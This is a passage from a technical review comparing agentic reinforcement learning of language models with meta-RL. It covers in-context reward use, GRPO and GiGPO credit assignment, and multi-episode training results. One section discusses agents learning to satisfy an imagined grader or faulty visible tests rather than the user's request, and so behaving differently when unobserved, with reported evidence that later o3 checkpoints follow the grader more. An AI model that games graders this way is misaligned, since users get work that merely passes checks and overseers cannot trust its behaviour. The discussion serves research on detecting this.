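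Kwon and colleagues then measured how the attempts affected what one model, Qwen-3.5-9B, wrote next. With no attempts in its context, 16.3% of its programs matched one of ten stored attempts. This rose to 34.3% when the context included all ten without scores, and was still about 27% when all ten were labelled as failures. They also measured how much the probability of a stored attempt changed when they added it to the context, and how much further it changed when they added a score. The score's effect was in the direction we would expect from RL, but it was at most 14% as large as the effect of the attempt itself. The scores had some influence, but seeing an attempt mostly made the model more likely to repeat it.

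Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the model's chance of repeating it from 3.0% to 13.2%. None of the changes to the scores had nearly as large an effect.

This seems to contradict Monea and colleagues, who found that inverting the feedback removed nearly all the gain. One likely reason is that the prompts revealed different amounts of the task. A programming problem states what the program should do, so a model can judge an old attempt without its score. In the classification task, the model has to find out which of many similar categories is correct in the dataset, and the feedback is its main evidence. If so, a visible reward matters most when the agent can't infer the reward function from the goal, as in RL². The studies also differ in other ways, including the models and the filtering, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

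Song and colleagues also found that performance fell when they set all the rewards to zero. Unlike leaving the rewards out, this gives the model false evidence that every attempt failed, which could itself be harmful. Kwon and colleagues left the score out in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments that both groups used, and found almost the same improvement as with true scores.

Larger models are also biased toward what is already in the context. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose chemistry and biology experiments, with all earlier results in the prompt. Exploration came up in 92% of their reasoning traces, yet the models mostly chose experiments close to those already listed. Removing the history restored exploration. The models weren't simply ignoring the data, because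 their beliefs moved more after new results than a Bayesian reasoner's would. Akke and colleagues also cite Gupta and colleagues (2025), who found that some open models did no worse when the experimental results were randomly shuffled.

These experiments suggest that untuned models can learn from a reward in context, but often learn more from the text around it. This partly supports the analogy with meta-RL, because an agent that can read a test log may not need a score. But it also means that improvement over several attempts isn't enough to show that a model has learned from reward. Kwon and colleagues didn't test models trained specifically to use rewards shown in context, or models with more than 100 billion parameters. Ordinary agentic RL does little to train a model to use such rewards, because the model can't use a score that never appears in its context to earn a higher one.

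### What the agent might learn to pursue

An agent trained with a hidden reward could learn to pursue any of several goals that earn it, such as passing the visible tests, satisfying the grader it imagines, or doing what the prompt asks. AI risk researchers care which of these it learns, because an agent that does the task only to satisfy a grader may behave differently when it doesn't expect to be checked.

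If the visible tests, the grader and the request all agree, these three policies write the same repair and earn the same reward, so the outer loop has no basis for favoring one over the others. But if a visible test is wrong and contradicts the request, each policy's reward depends on what the grader checks.

| What the grader checks | Passing the visible tests | Satisfying the imagined grader | Doing what the prompt asks |
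|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty visible test | 1 | 1 if the agent guesses correctly | 0 |
| The request as written | 0 | 1 if the agent guesses correctly | 1 |

The middle policy loses reward only when it guesses wrongly, so better hidden tests don't necessarily train it away. Such tests penalize an agent that aims only at the visible tests, provided conflicts are common enough. If 1% of tasks contain a conflict, two policies that differ only on those tasks have average scores no more than 0.01 apart. With 16 randomly chosen tasks per training step, as in Mehta and colleagues' setup, about 85% of steps would contain no conflict. Developers also remove faulty tasks, which makes the reward more accurate but leaves fewer tasks that could distinguish the policies.

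In RL², the network receives its reward as an input, so we could change that input to test whether the network has learned to pursue it. A coding agent usually has no such input. To pursue reward, it would have to estimate the reward from the prompt, the visible tests and whatever it has learned about graders. Evidence that an RL² agent pursues a displayed reward therefore doesn't carry over directly to coding agents, whether or not either agent is a mesa-optimizer.

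Two experiments have tested these possible targets against each other, with different results. Kwon and colleagues reversed the scores shown in the context, so that the programs that did worst on the tests got the highest numbers. As attempts accumulated in its context, Qwen-3.5-9B still improved almost as much as it did with true scores, so it didn't adopt the displayed number as its goal. It may have followed the request, or the number may just have had little influence on it.

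In Højmark and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the late checkpoint of o3 followed the grader more than the early one did. So a model can become more sensitive to reward through its beliefs about the grader, even if it doesn't receive reward as an input the way an RL² agent does.

Neither experiment trained agents on tasks where visible tests conflicted with hidden ones. A more direct experiment would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, some of which include a visible test that contradicts the request. One copy's grader would reward passing the faulty test, and the other's would reward fulfilling the request. Researchers could then give both copies new tasks with such conflicts, along with evidence that the grader now rewards the opposite behavior. An agent that had learned to follow the tests or the request would keep doing so, while one that had learned to satisfy the grader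 would switch.

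## How credit is assigned: discounted returns and group comparisons

Even a grader that checks the right thing returns only one number for a rollout that may contain hundreds of choices, so the outer loop must determine which choices to make more likely. RL² and agentic RL both use an *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected from the agent's usual behaviour, but they calculate it differently.

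### Credit within a trial

The RL² outer loop maximizes the expected discounted return over a whole trial. Duan and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 in their experiments.

Let hₜ be everything the agent remembers at step t, counting steps across all the trial's episodes. Duan and colleagues also train a recurrent network to predict V(hₜ), the discounted reward still to come given that history. This prediction is the *baseline*. The simplest advantage for the action at step t is the return from that step onwards minus V(hₜ). They can also build the advantage from one-step surprises:

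δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

An action gets credit for the prediction error at its own step and at later steps, with the weight multiplied by γλ for each step of delay. Duan and colleagues set λ to 0.3 for bandits and 0.99 for mazes.

Because V depends on the history, an action can get credit for the information it reveals. For the server with two equally likely configurations, suppose the agent runs the diagnostic command half the time. It always succeeds after running the command and succeeds half the time otherwise, so V starts at 0.75. With γ = 1, the diagnostic output raises V to 1, and the command gets a credit of +0.25 before any reward arrives. If the agent then lists the same folder again, V stays at 1 and that command gets no credit.

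### The group as a baseline

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without the value network, or *critic*. A critic is usually about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to make it accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. GRPO instead computes the group-relative advantage of rollout i as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

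where R is the list of the group's scores and std is their standard deviation. Every token the model wrote in rollout i gets the same Aᵢ.

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

The model learns nothing from a group with no success, even if one rollout found the cause of the bug. A critic could still have given that rollout credit at the moment it found the cause. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that, with eight attempts per problem, 44% of groups would be all correct or all wrong.

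The group mean also contains information that the RL² baseline lacks. All eight sandboxes start identical, so the mean estimates how well the policy does on this particular task, including the effect of anything hidden from the agent. V(h₀) averages over all the tasks the agent might be facing. The extra information doesn't bias the update, because subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the agent's actions leaves the expected update unchanged. (The mean includes the rollout's own score, but this only shrinks the update by a constant factor, 7/8 for a group of eight.) Subtracting the mean also removes the noise caused by differences in task difficulty. However, the mean is the same at step 1 and step 200, so it doesn't reflect what the agent learned in between.

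### A useful probe and a wasted step

In a successful rollout, the tokens of the diagnostic command get +1.73, and so do the tokens of a third listing of the same folder. Training still reinforces the right behaviour, because a useless command turns up in failures as well as successes and its credit averages out to zero over many groups. But the outer loop needs more data to separate the two commands.

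For pass-or-fail scores, Bay and Yearick show that the update from one group is exactly

std(R) × (s₊ − s₋)

where s₊ is the average direction in weight space that makes the successful rollouts more likely, and s₋ is the same for the failed ones. So a command becomes more likely to the extent that it is more common among the successes than among the failures.

Suppose the agent runs a diagnostic in half its rollouts, and the diagnostic raises the chance of success from 10% to 40%. The agent also runs a useless command in a separate, randomly chosen half of its rollouts. In groups with two successes and six failures, the diagnostic appears in 80% of the successes and 40% of the failures on average, a difference of 40 percentage points. For the useless command, the average difference is zero, but in any one group it is typically off by about 41 points in either direction. A single group is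 therefore weak evidence of which command helped. Averaging over a hundred such groups reduces the noise to about 4 points, which is small enough to tell the diagnostic from the useless command.

A long rollout contains many useless commands, and each adds noise. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) attributes the higher variance to one score standing for many different tokens, which it calls "reward aliasing". If the agent always lists the folder right after running the diagnostic, no amount of data will separate their effects, and the agent will learn to do both.

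The original GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which causes a second distortion. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this penalizes long failures less per token than short ones. A failed rollout of 10,000 tokens pushes down the probability of each token a tenth as hard as a failed rollout of 1,000. Among successes, the same division favours short rollouts. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation.

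### Finer credit

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents GiGPO, a method that assigns some credit to individual steps without a critic. GiGPO finds environment states that occur more than once in the rollouts on a task, groups the actions taken from each such state, and compares their discounted returns, with γ = 0.95. Each action's advantage is the usual advantage for its whole rollout plus a second advantage from this comparison.

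In the paper's shopping example, one rollout opens the wrong item, returns to the results page, opens the right item and buys it. Another goes to the next page of results and fails. Of the three actions taken from the results page, opening the right item ranks first and going to the next page ranks last. Opening the wrong item ranks second because it also preceded the purchase, but by more steps. Without the discount, opening the right item and opening the wrong one would tie.

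Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shop. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. PPO is a standard algorithm that uses a critic.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with critic | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
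| GiGPO, dividing by std | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, not dividing | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

Step-level comparison helped in every column. The critic did slightly better than GRPO with the larger model and much worse with the smaller one on ALFWorld, so a critic is not always the better source of credit.

GiGPO depends on states recurring, as more than 65% did in ALFWorld. In a software project, two rollouts that edit files differently may never reach the same state again, and GiGPO then reduces to GRPO. GiGPO also groups steps by the state of the environment, while a meta-RL value function evaluates the whole history. An agent that returns to the results page knowing that the second item is wrong is therefore grouped with one that hasn't opened any items. Part of the difference between their returns comes from what they already knew rather than from which link was the better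 choice.

*Process rewards* score intermediate steps directly. In DeepSeekMath, a second model scores each step of a solution, and each token receives the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. For agents, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) identifies a danger in combining such rewards with GRPO. Suppose a small bonus tracks the change in estimated progress at each step. The changes add up to the difference between the last estimate and the first, so the bonus can alter the return only slightly. But if all eight rollouts fail the task, they may differ only in their bonuses, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference. If four failures receive a total bonus of 0.01 and four receive nothing, their advantages are about +1 and −1, the same as if the first four had succeeded.

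Coarse credit can also be useful. Lin and colleagues chose GRPO for ORBIT partly because it ignores intermediate signals. They cite a report on Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, which observed that a model trained without a value function was freer to make mistakes and recover from them. A critic might penalize an instructive mistake if its estimates reflect only visible progress, but not if they accurately include the value of the information gained.

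The developers of K2-Horizon, MiMo-V2.6 and Cursor's model all compare rollouts within a group, but the one-rollout method used for GLM-5.2 can't do this. Academic papers often use GiGPO. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) trains agents with both GRPO and GiGPO, and *State2State* (2026) uses GiGPO to test whether the training stage it proposes still helps when credit is assigned more finely.

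### What dividing by the standard deviation optimizes

Subtracting the group mean is harmless, but dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective. Let p be the current policy's success rate on one task. In a very large group, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). If the rollouts come from the current weights, the expected update before the division is ∇p, the direction in weight space that raises p fastest. After the division it is

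∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[ 2·arcsin(√p) ]

because the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO with the division therefore maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over tasks. Without it, the objective is the average success rate.

Davis and Recht (2025) derive this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, as do Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also proves it. The new objective gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. An improvement of one percentage point counts 2.3 times as much on a task with a 5% or 95% success rate as on one with a 50% success rate.

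Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain success rate, but they note that the choice may not matter much. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every problem, so training a model flexible enough to do that leads to the same result with either one. This argument assumes the model can raise its success rate on one task without lowering it on another. An agent that can't tell two tasks apart has to behave the same way on both, so it may have to do worse on one to do better on the other.

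### A safe policy and a gamble

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely variants, A and B, and no command reveals which one the agent has. All rollouts in a group share the same variant.

| Policy | Success on A | Success on B | Expected return | Average of 2·arcsin(√p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.77 |
| Gamble | 100% | 10% | 0.55 | 1.89 |

The safe policy has the higher expected return, but the normalized objective favours the gamble. Raising success on A from 60% to 100% adds 1.37 to 2·arcsin(√p) for that variant, while lowering success on B from 60% to 10% subtracts only 1.13. The curve gets steeper towards both ends, so the bias can also favour the safe policy. If the safe policy succeeded 30% of the time on both variants, and the gamble succeeded 64% of the time on A and never on B, the gamble would have the higher expected return (0.32 to 0.30), but the normalized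 objective would be higher for the safe policy (1.16 to 0.93).

The problem arises because the divisor depends on the hidden variant. If the developer drew a new variant for every rollout, a group's overall success rate would be 60% with the safe policy and 55% with the gamble, and the arcsine would preserve that order. Liu and colleagues note that RL implementations more often normalize advantages over the whole batch. That scales every task by the same factor, so it wouldn't favour the gamble either.

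Group size matters too. Davis and Recht give an exact formula for the objective with finite groups, and putting the two policies into it gives:

| Rollouts per group | Safe | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 32 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| 64 | 1.59 | 1.62 |

With groups of eight rollouts, the safe policy still wins. As success on A approaches 100%, every rollout succeeds in most small groups, and those groups stop contributing, which removes much of the gamble's advantage. A milder distortion remains, because a gamble that succeeds 100% and 18% of the time has an expected return of 0.59, and with groups of eight it beats the safe policy by 1.26 to 1.24.

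Training also may not find the gamble, even when gambling has the higher value. Suppose the agent gambles in some fraction of its rollouts and plays safe in the rest. In the limit of large groups, the normalized update makes gambling more common only if that fraction is already above 60%. Below that, it trains the agent to play safe, as maximizing expected return would. The result therefore depends on how often the model gambled before RL. If the agent could easily find out which variant it had, both objectives would favour checking first.

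The closest experimental evidence comes from *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), which trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the log of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome. As in the variant above, all predictions in a group were scored against the same outcome, which was hidden from the model. In an artificial problem with known probabilities, GRPO made the model extremely overconfident. It ended up predicting 99%, the highest probability it could give, for any category where "yes" was more likely than "no".

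They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, with only four rollouts per question. The average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy barely changed (67% and 68%), so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Their rewards aren't pass-or-fail, so the arcsine formula doesn't apply, but the cause is similar. Once the model's predictions move above 50%, their rewards vary more when the outcome is "no". Dividing by that larger spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

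Several recent methods leave out the division. In ORBIT, Lin and colleagues only subtract the group mean, so their training doesn't have this bias. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) uses unnormalized advantages throughout. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) multiplies by a fixed number instead, because the division can give scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 much the same advantages as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Rewards rose faster that way, although the paper describes the division as often reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards.

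On ordinary benchmarks, the choice often makes little difference. The two versions of GiGPO were within three points of each other, and in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), four variants of GRPO with different normalization ended within four points of one another on a one-billion-parameter model. Leaving out the division can also hurt. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call tools with separate rewards for correctness and format. The model used the correct format 76% of the time with the division and never without it. None of these comparisons was designed to include tasks that look identical to the agent but need different behaviour, so they provide little evidence about the gamble.

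### When the information arrives

In the RL² maze, the agent loses 0.04 points per step, so 25 steps of searching cancel out the reward for finding the target. In the small mazes, successful agents took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second, so remembering the maze was worth about half a point. Discounting also favors reaching the target sooner, since a reward 100 steps away counts for only 0.37 of its value when γ is 0.99.

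With a single score at the end and no discount, it makes no difference when the agent gathers its information. Suppose one rollout runs the diagnostic, repairs the server and submits, while another runs forty irrelevant commands first. Both score 1 and get the same advantage. If all eight rollouts succeed, the outer loop doesn't train the agent to be faster. A discount of 0.99 per command would give the first rollout a return of 0.97 and the second 0.65. A step limit or a length penalty like Cursor's also creates some pressure to gather information early.

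A discount that suits a short task can be far too strong for a long one. In WebShop, where episodes last at most 15 steps, a discount of 0.95 per step works well, but over 100 tool calls it would leave only 0.6% of the final reward. A per-token discount would have to be even closer to 1, with γ at about 0.99993 for the reward to keep half its value over 10,000 tokens. Developers who leave out the discount avoid this problem, but they also remove the agent's incentive to finish quickly. If they use a discount and also divide by the standard deviation, a group of successes that differ only slightly in speed gets advantages as large as a group split between success and failure.

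Adding up scores over several episodes favors gathering information early, even without a discount. ORBIT counts successes over three episodes, so an agent that works out the task in the first episode can succeed in the next two, while one that works it out in the second has only one left. LaMer, a related method, discounts later episodes. Such a discount can remove the reason to explore. On the two-armed machine, trying arm 2 first gives up 0.05 now to gain 0.095 later, so it increases the discounted return only if γ is above 0.53.

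### Does exploration need long-horizon credit?

By that reasoning, an agent trained with no credit for later episodes shouldn't explore for their sake. Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested this in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, along with whether exploration depends on tasks repeating and on the agent remembering earlier episodes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to estimate the value of each action, with no bonus for exploring. The tasks were three-armed bandits and Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. Each task repeated for a random number of episodes before changing. The scores below run from 0 for random play to 1 for an agent that already knows the task.

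| Condition | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes per task on average, context of 1,024 tokens | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 3 episodes per task | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Context of 32 tokens | −0.05 | not reported |
| No credit for later episodes | about the same as the first row | 0.41 |

Repetition and memory were both necessary. The agent needed more memory in Frozen Lake, where episodes are longer. But removing credit for later episodes had no appreciable effect on the agent's performance in the bandit tasks, and the agent still kept more than half its score in Frozen Lake.

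Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent was doing something like *Thompson sampling*, a method that draws a random guess about each arm from its current beliefs and then pulls the arm that looks best. The transformer's value estimates may vary irregularly with the text in its context when it has little evidence, and become more stable as it gets more. Its choices would then be varied at first and consistent later, even though training never rewarded it for exploring. They found that the agent's choices did become less random with experience, which supports this explanation. They acknowledge that the mechanism has no theoretical proof, and in Frozen Lake it evidently did not fully replace long-horizon credit.

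A single agentic rollout meets the memory condition, and its final score gives early commands credit for what they make possible later, but it doesn't include a second episode on the same task. The result suggests that an agent might explore across episodes without being trained to, if a user or developer gave it several attempts and kept its context between them.

However, Rentschler and Roberts trained on data from uniformly random actions, so the agent saw the results of every kind of choice regardless of its objective. They also filled its context with random play before each test. An agent trained with GRPO learns from its own rollouts, and if none of them includes a particular probe, the group comparison can't credit that probe.

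## Experiments that train language agents over several episodes

Several research groups have compared language agents trained on single attempts with agents trained on multi-episode trials. If ordinary agentic RL amounted to meta-RL, an agent trained on single attempts should make good use of several attempts once it can remember them, and multi-episode training should add little.

For a fair comparison, the single-episode and multi-episode agents need the same starting model, the same tasks and about the same number of training episodes. Both also need access to their earlier attempts during testing. If only the multi-episode agent has that access, it may do better just because it has a memory.

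### Three attempts at one task

LaMer, a method from Jiang and colleagues, comes close to meeting these conditions. It trains Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, by giving it up to three episodes on a task, each from the same starting state. After a failed episode, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. It keeps the reflection and the record of the attempt in its context. Actions in earlier episodes also receive credit for a later success, with a discount factor of 0.6 per episode.

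For each task, LaMer's update uses eight trials of up to three episodes each, while the ordinary RL agent's uses 24 independent episodes, so LaMer never learns from more episodes than its baseline. LaMer and the strongest baseline both use GiGPO, the step-level version of group comparison, so they differ mainly in how their episodes are linked.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three. In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets, and in MineSweeper it clears a grid with three hidden mines. WebShop is the simulated shop.

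| | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, one attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| LaMer, one attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| GiGPO, three attempts without memory | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| GiGPO, three attempts with memory | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer, three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

In the main comparison, the GiGPO agent could not see its earlier attempts. An additional test gave it the same kind of memory as LaMer, which helped on two games and slightly hurt on the third. LaMer still led by 8 to 15 points. (The paper's abstract reports the gains over the baseline without memory, but swaps the figures for MineSweeper and WebShop.)

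These figures count a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds, so an agent can raise its score by trying different things, even if it learns nothing from its failures. Of the MineSweeper boards it failed at first, LaMer solved 40% on the second attempt, compared with 6% for GiGPO without memory. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary RL made the agent's attempts less varied, while LaMer preserved more of the original model's variety. Some of LaMer's lead may therefore come from this variety. Testing the trained LaMer agent without its memory would show how much, but they don't report such a test.

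LaMer's first attempts were worse than GiGPO's on MineSweeper and WebShop. We would expect this from an agent that gives up some early success for information, as in pulling arm 2 first. But LaMer also trained on only a third as many first attempts as GiGPO, which could have the same effect. With Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model, LaMer was ahead from the first attempt. On Sokoban, its success rate rose only from 17.6% to 20.3% over three attempts, so most of its lead over GiGPO's 6.3% did not come from retrying.

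Sokoban also shows the agent the whole board, so there is no hidden task variable to discover. A failed attempt can still reveal that a plan doesn't work, which evidently helps a small model that plans poorly. LaMer's lead over the baseline with memory was larger on the two games with hidden information. Meta-RL would predict this pattern, but three games are too few to establish it.

LaMer's results depended heavily on what the agent remembered. Jiang and colleagues trained one version that kept only its reflections and another that kept only the records of its attempts. The reflection-only version did slightly better than the full method on every game, but the records-only version solved only 34.8% of Sokoban tasks, fewer than GiGPO with no memory. Part of LaMer's inner loop is designed by hand, because the agent is prompted to write a diagnosis and a plan, whereas an RL² network has to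 learn what to extract from its experience.

In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results from LaMer, which they used as a baseline for their own three-episode method. They also started from Qwen3-4B. In their tests, LaMer scored below GiGPO on WebShop (70.3% against 79.7%), Sokoban and a simple form of poker. It scored slightly higher than GiGPO on ALFWorld, the simulated household, and much higher on tic-tac-toe. Their method, MAGE, reached 100% on WebShop and matched or beat both on every task.

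In MAGE, Yang and colleagues reward each episode for its improvement over the previous one. Without a discount, these differences add up to the score of the last episode, as in final-episode-reward meta-RL. They use a discount of 0.6, so earlier scores still count. If we apply it as LaMer does, the last episode's score has 36% of the weight in the return for a first-episode action, compared with 18% in LaMer.

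When Yang and colleagues switched to LaMer's kind of reward, their agent improved by only about 0.8 points across episodes on WebShop. When they removed credit for later episodes, the agent still improved from one episode to the next but ended with lower scores than MAGE. The second result partly agrees with Rentschler and Roberts, whose agent also explored without such credit. Together, the results suggest that the benefit of multi-episode training over ordinary RL, if any, depends on how the objective divides credit between episodes.

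### Games left out of training

An agent that learns how to retry MineSweeper may not learn how to retry other tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested whether this skill transfers between tasks in ALFWorld by training on four kinds of chore and testing on two others. LaMer succeeded at 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary RL. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because the new chores use the same simulated houses and mostly the same commands.

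ORBIT is a harder one. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, MineSweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack, with three episodes per task, and tested it on Maze and Mastermind. Their ordinary RL agent trained on the same five games but received reward for only a single episode. ORBIT doesn't ask for reflections. After 100 updates, the success rates in the third episode were:

| | Maze | Mastermind |
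|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Single-episode RL | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

These are success rates for the third episode alone, so varied guessing can't raise them as it can raise LaMer's scores. In Mastermind, the agent has three guesses per episode to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. After each guess, it learns how many digits are right and how many of those are in the right place. Counting the possible answers to each guess shows that no strategy can find more than 57 of the 120 possible codes (47.5%) in three guesses without information from earlier episodes. ORBIT's agent must therefore use what it learned in earlier episodes to reach 59%. That rate is still far from optimal, because a careful player would nearly always know the code by the third episode.

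On Mastermind, the prediction that multi-episode training adds little is clearly wrong, because single-episode RL left the agent slightly worse than before training. On Maze, single-episode RL produced about 70% of ORBIT's improvement. Lin and colleagues also counted the new states that agents visited in a second episode after failing the first. The average was 1.6 before training, 4.1 after single-episode RL and 4.7 after ORBIT, so single-episode RL had already taught the agent most of the habit of trying something different after a failure.

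ORBIT's outer loop also had less to learn than RL²'s. Its system prompt tells the model that it will face the same task over several episodes and should use earlier ones to succeed faster, whereas an RL² agent has to work this out from its rewards. The prompt is realistic, because a user can give a language agent the same instruction, but it means that ORBIT only has to train the agent to follow the strategy well.

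PAPRIKA, an earlier method from Tajwar and colleagues (2025), trains models on preferences between sampled runs from many interactive tasks. Lin and colleagues report that it scored 2% on Mastermind. PAPRIKA and ORBIT use different training signals and different tasks, so the difference in their scores can't be attributed to multi-episode training.

### Finding evidence and using it

An agent can fail to benefit from earlier attempts because it didn't gather useful information, or because it gathered the information and ignored it. In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that separates these two causes.

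In one experiment, an agent plays ten games in a row that share a hidden rule. In number guessing, for example, the agent must find a number between 1 and 1,000 and is told after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. At first, the best strategy is to halve the range with each guess. But the targets always come from the same small set, so an agent that notices this can open later games by guessing one of the recurring numbers.

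One experiment used GRPO to train one Qwen3-8B agent on single games and another on sequences of ten games, where the reward was the total over the sequence. Both agents then played sequences of ten games with their history in context.

| Game | Total reward: untrained | Single-game RL | Ten-game RL | Change from first to last game: single-game RL | Ten-game RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.23 | 3.36 | 5.78 | −11% | +75% |
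| Mastermind | 4.32 | 5.12 | 7.13 | −18% | +3% |
| Hangman | 3.47 | 5.53 | 6.48 | −5% | +5% |
| Word ladder | 5.35 | 8.80 | 9.20 | −2% | +1% |
| Secretary | 4.58 | 7.07 | 7.60 | +3% | +24% |
| Wordle | 2.54 | 3.26 | 6.23 | −61% | +11% |

These figures imply that both agents scored about 0.35 in the first game of number guessing. In the tenth game, the single-game agent scored 0.31 and the ten-game agent scored 0.63. Learning to play single games well did not teach the single-game agent to look for what the games had in common.

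In Wordle, the single-game agent started at about 0.62, slightly ahead of the other agent, and fell to 0.24 by the last game. An agent that ignored its history would have stayed level, so the growing record of old games seems to have made this one play worse, perhaps because it had never trained with so much in its context. Some of the advantage of multi-episode training may therefore come from practice with long histories rather than from learning to learn. A control agent trained on ten unrelated games in one context would help to separate these effects.

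Mittal and colleagues then had one agent play the first few games and another take over with the same history. In number guessing, replacing the single-game agent with the ten-game agent raised the later reward by 1% to 17% when done in the early games, and by 13% to 30% when done in the later games. The ten-game agent was therefore better mainly at using the evidence, although the balance between gathering and using evidence differed in other types of game.

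This makes sense in number guessing, because an agent that finds the target also learns which number came up, without giving up any reward. If agents can usually learn useful facts in other tasks without giving up much reward, the skill missing from ordinary RL may be more about noticing that an old result applies to a new task than about exploring deliberately.

One of their results favours ordinary RL. An agent trained on one game at a time, but on four kinds of game, earned a total reward of 6.73 in number guessing, compared with 6.28 for an agent trained on sequences of number guessing alone. Its score also rose by 14% from the first game to the last, so variety in ordinary RL can apparently produce some adaptation across tasks. But the same agent's score fell by 43% over a sequence of secretary games, where the player must decide when to stop and accept a candidate. An agent trained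 on sequences from all four kinds of game did better than this agent on every kind.

Transfer to a new game was weaker. Mittal and colleagues trained on sequences from three kinds of game and tested on the fourth. The average total reward was 14% higher than before training, but they reported no comparison with ordinary RL.

### Search, science and larger models

Most of these experiments use toy games, but *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to answer factual questions with a search engine. Each episode ends with an answer, after which the agent reflects on its work so far and searches again with the earlier episodes in its context. The agent is never told whether an answer was correct, either in training or in use, though the outer loop scores every answer.

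The MR-Search agent doesn't see its score, which makes the method closer to ordinary agentic RL than LaMer, where the prompt states when the agent has failed. The MR-Search agent has to judge from the search results whether its first answer was good enough. It can't use past rewards to identify a hidden reward function, but it can notice that it relied on a weak source or never checked one part of the question.

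Across their benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues report average relative improvements of 9.2% to 19.3% over strong baselines, so an accuracy of 40% would rise to between 44% and 48%. They also let an ordinary RL search agent reflect and search again and, in a separate test, answer several times and choose the most common answer. MR-Search did better than the agent in both tests, and its accuracy kept rising with more rounds of reflection. So on a fairly realistic task, giving an ordinary RL agent extra attempts was not enough for it to get their full benefit.

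In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba trained a larger model on sequences of related tasks. The agent writes a hint to itself after each task and reads it before the next. Each action gets credit for success on the current task and on later ones. They first trained Qwen3-8B on a version of Frozen Lake where the commands are A, B, C and D. Each new environment randomly assigns these letters to the four directions, so the agent may fall into a hole before it has worked out which letter means "left".

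Training on sequences of four tasks raised success on the first task from 18% to 45% and on the fourth from 28% to 76%, so the improvement from first to fourth grew from 10 percentage points to about 31. Success on the first task has a limit that training can't remove, because the agent can't know the letters in advance.

They then trained Qwen3.6-27B to infer an equation from measurements, control a system with unknown parameters, and find low-cost routes through a grid with unknown costs. The trained model clearly beat the newer Qwen3.8-27B and roughly matched Qwen3.8-Max, although the two 3.8 models ran with reasoning switched off or set to low effort. Before training, having its own hints and the costs it had already seen made Qwen3.6-27B do worse on later grid tasks than on the first. Training taught it to use that information.

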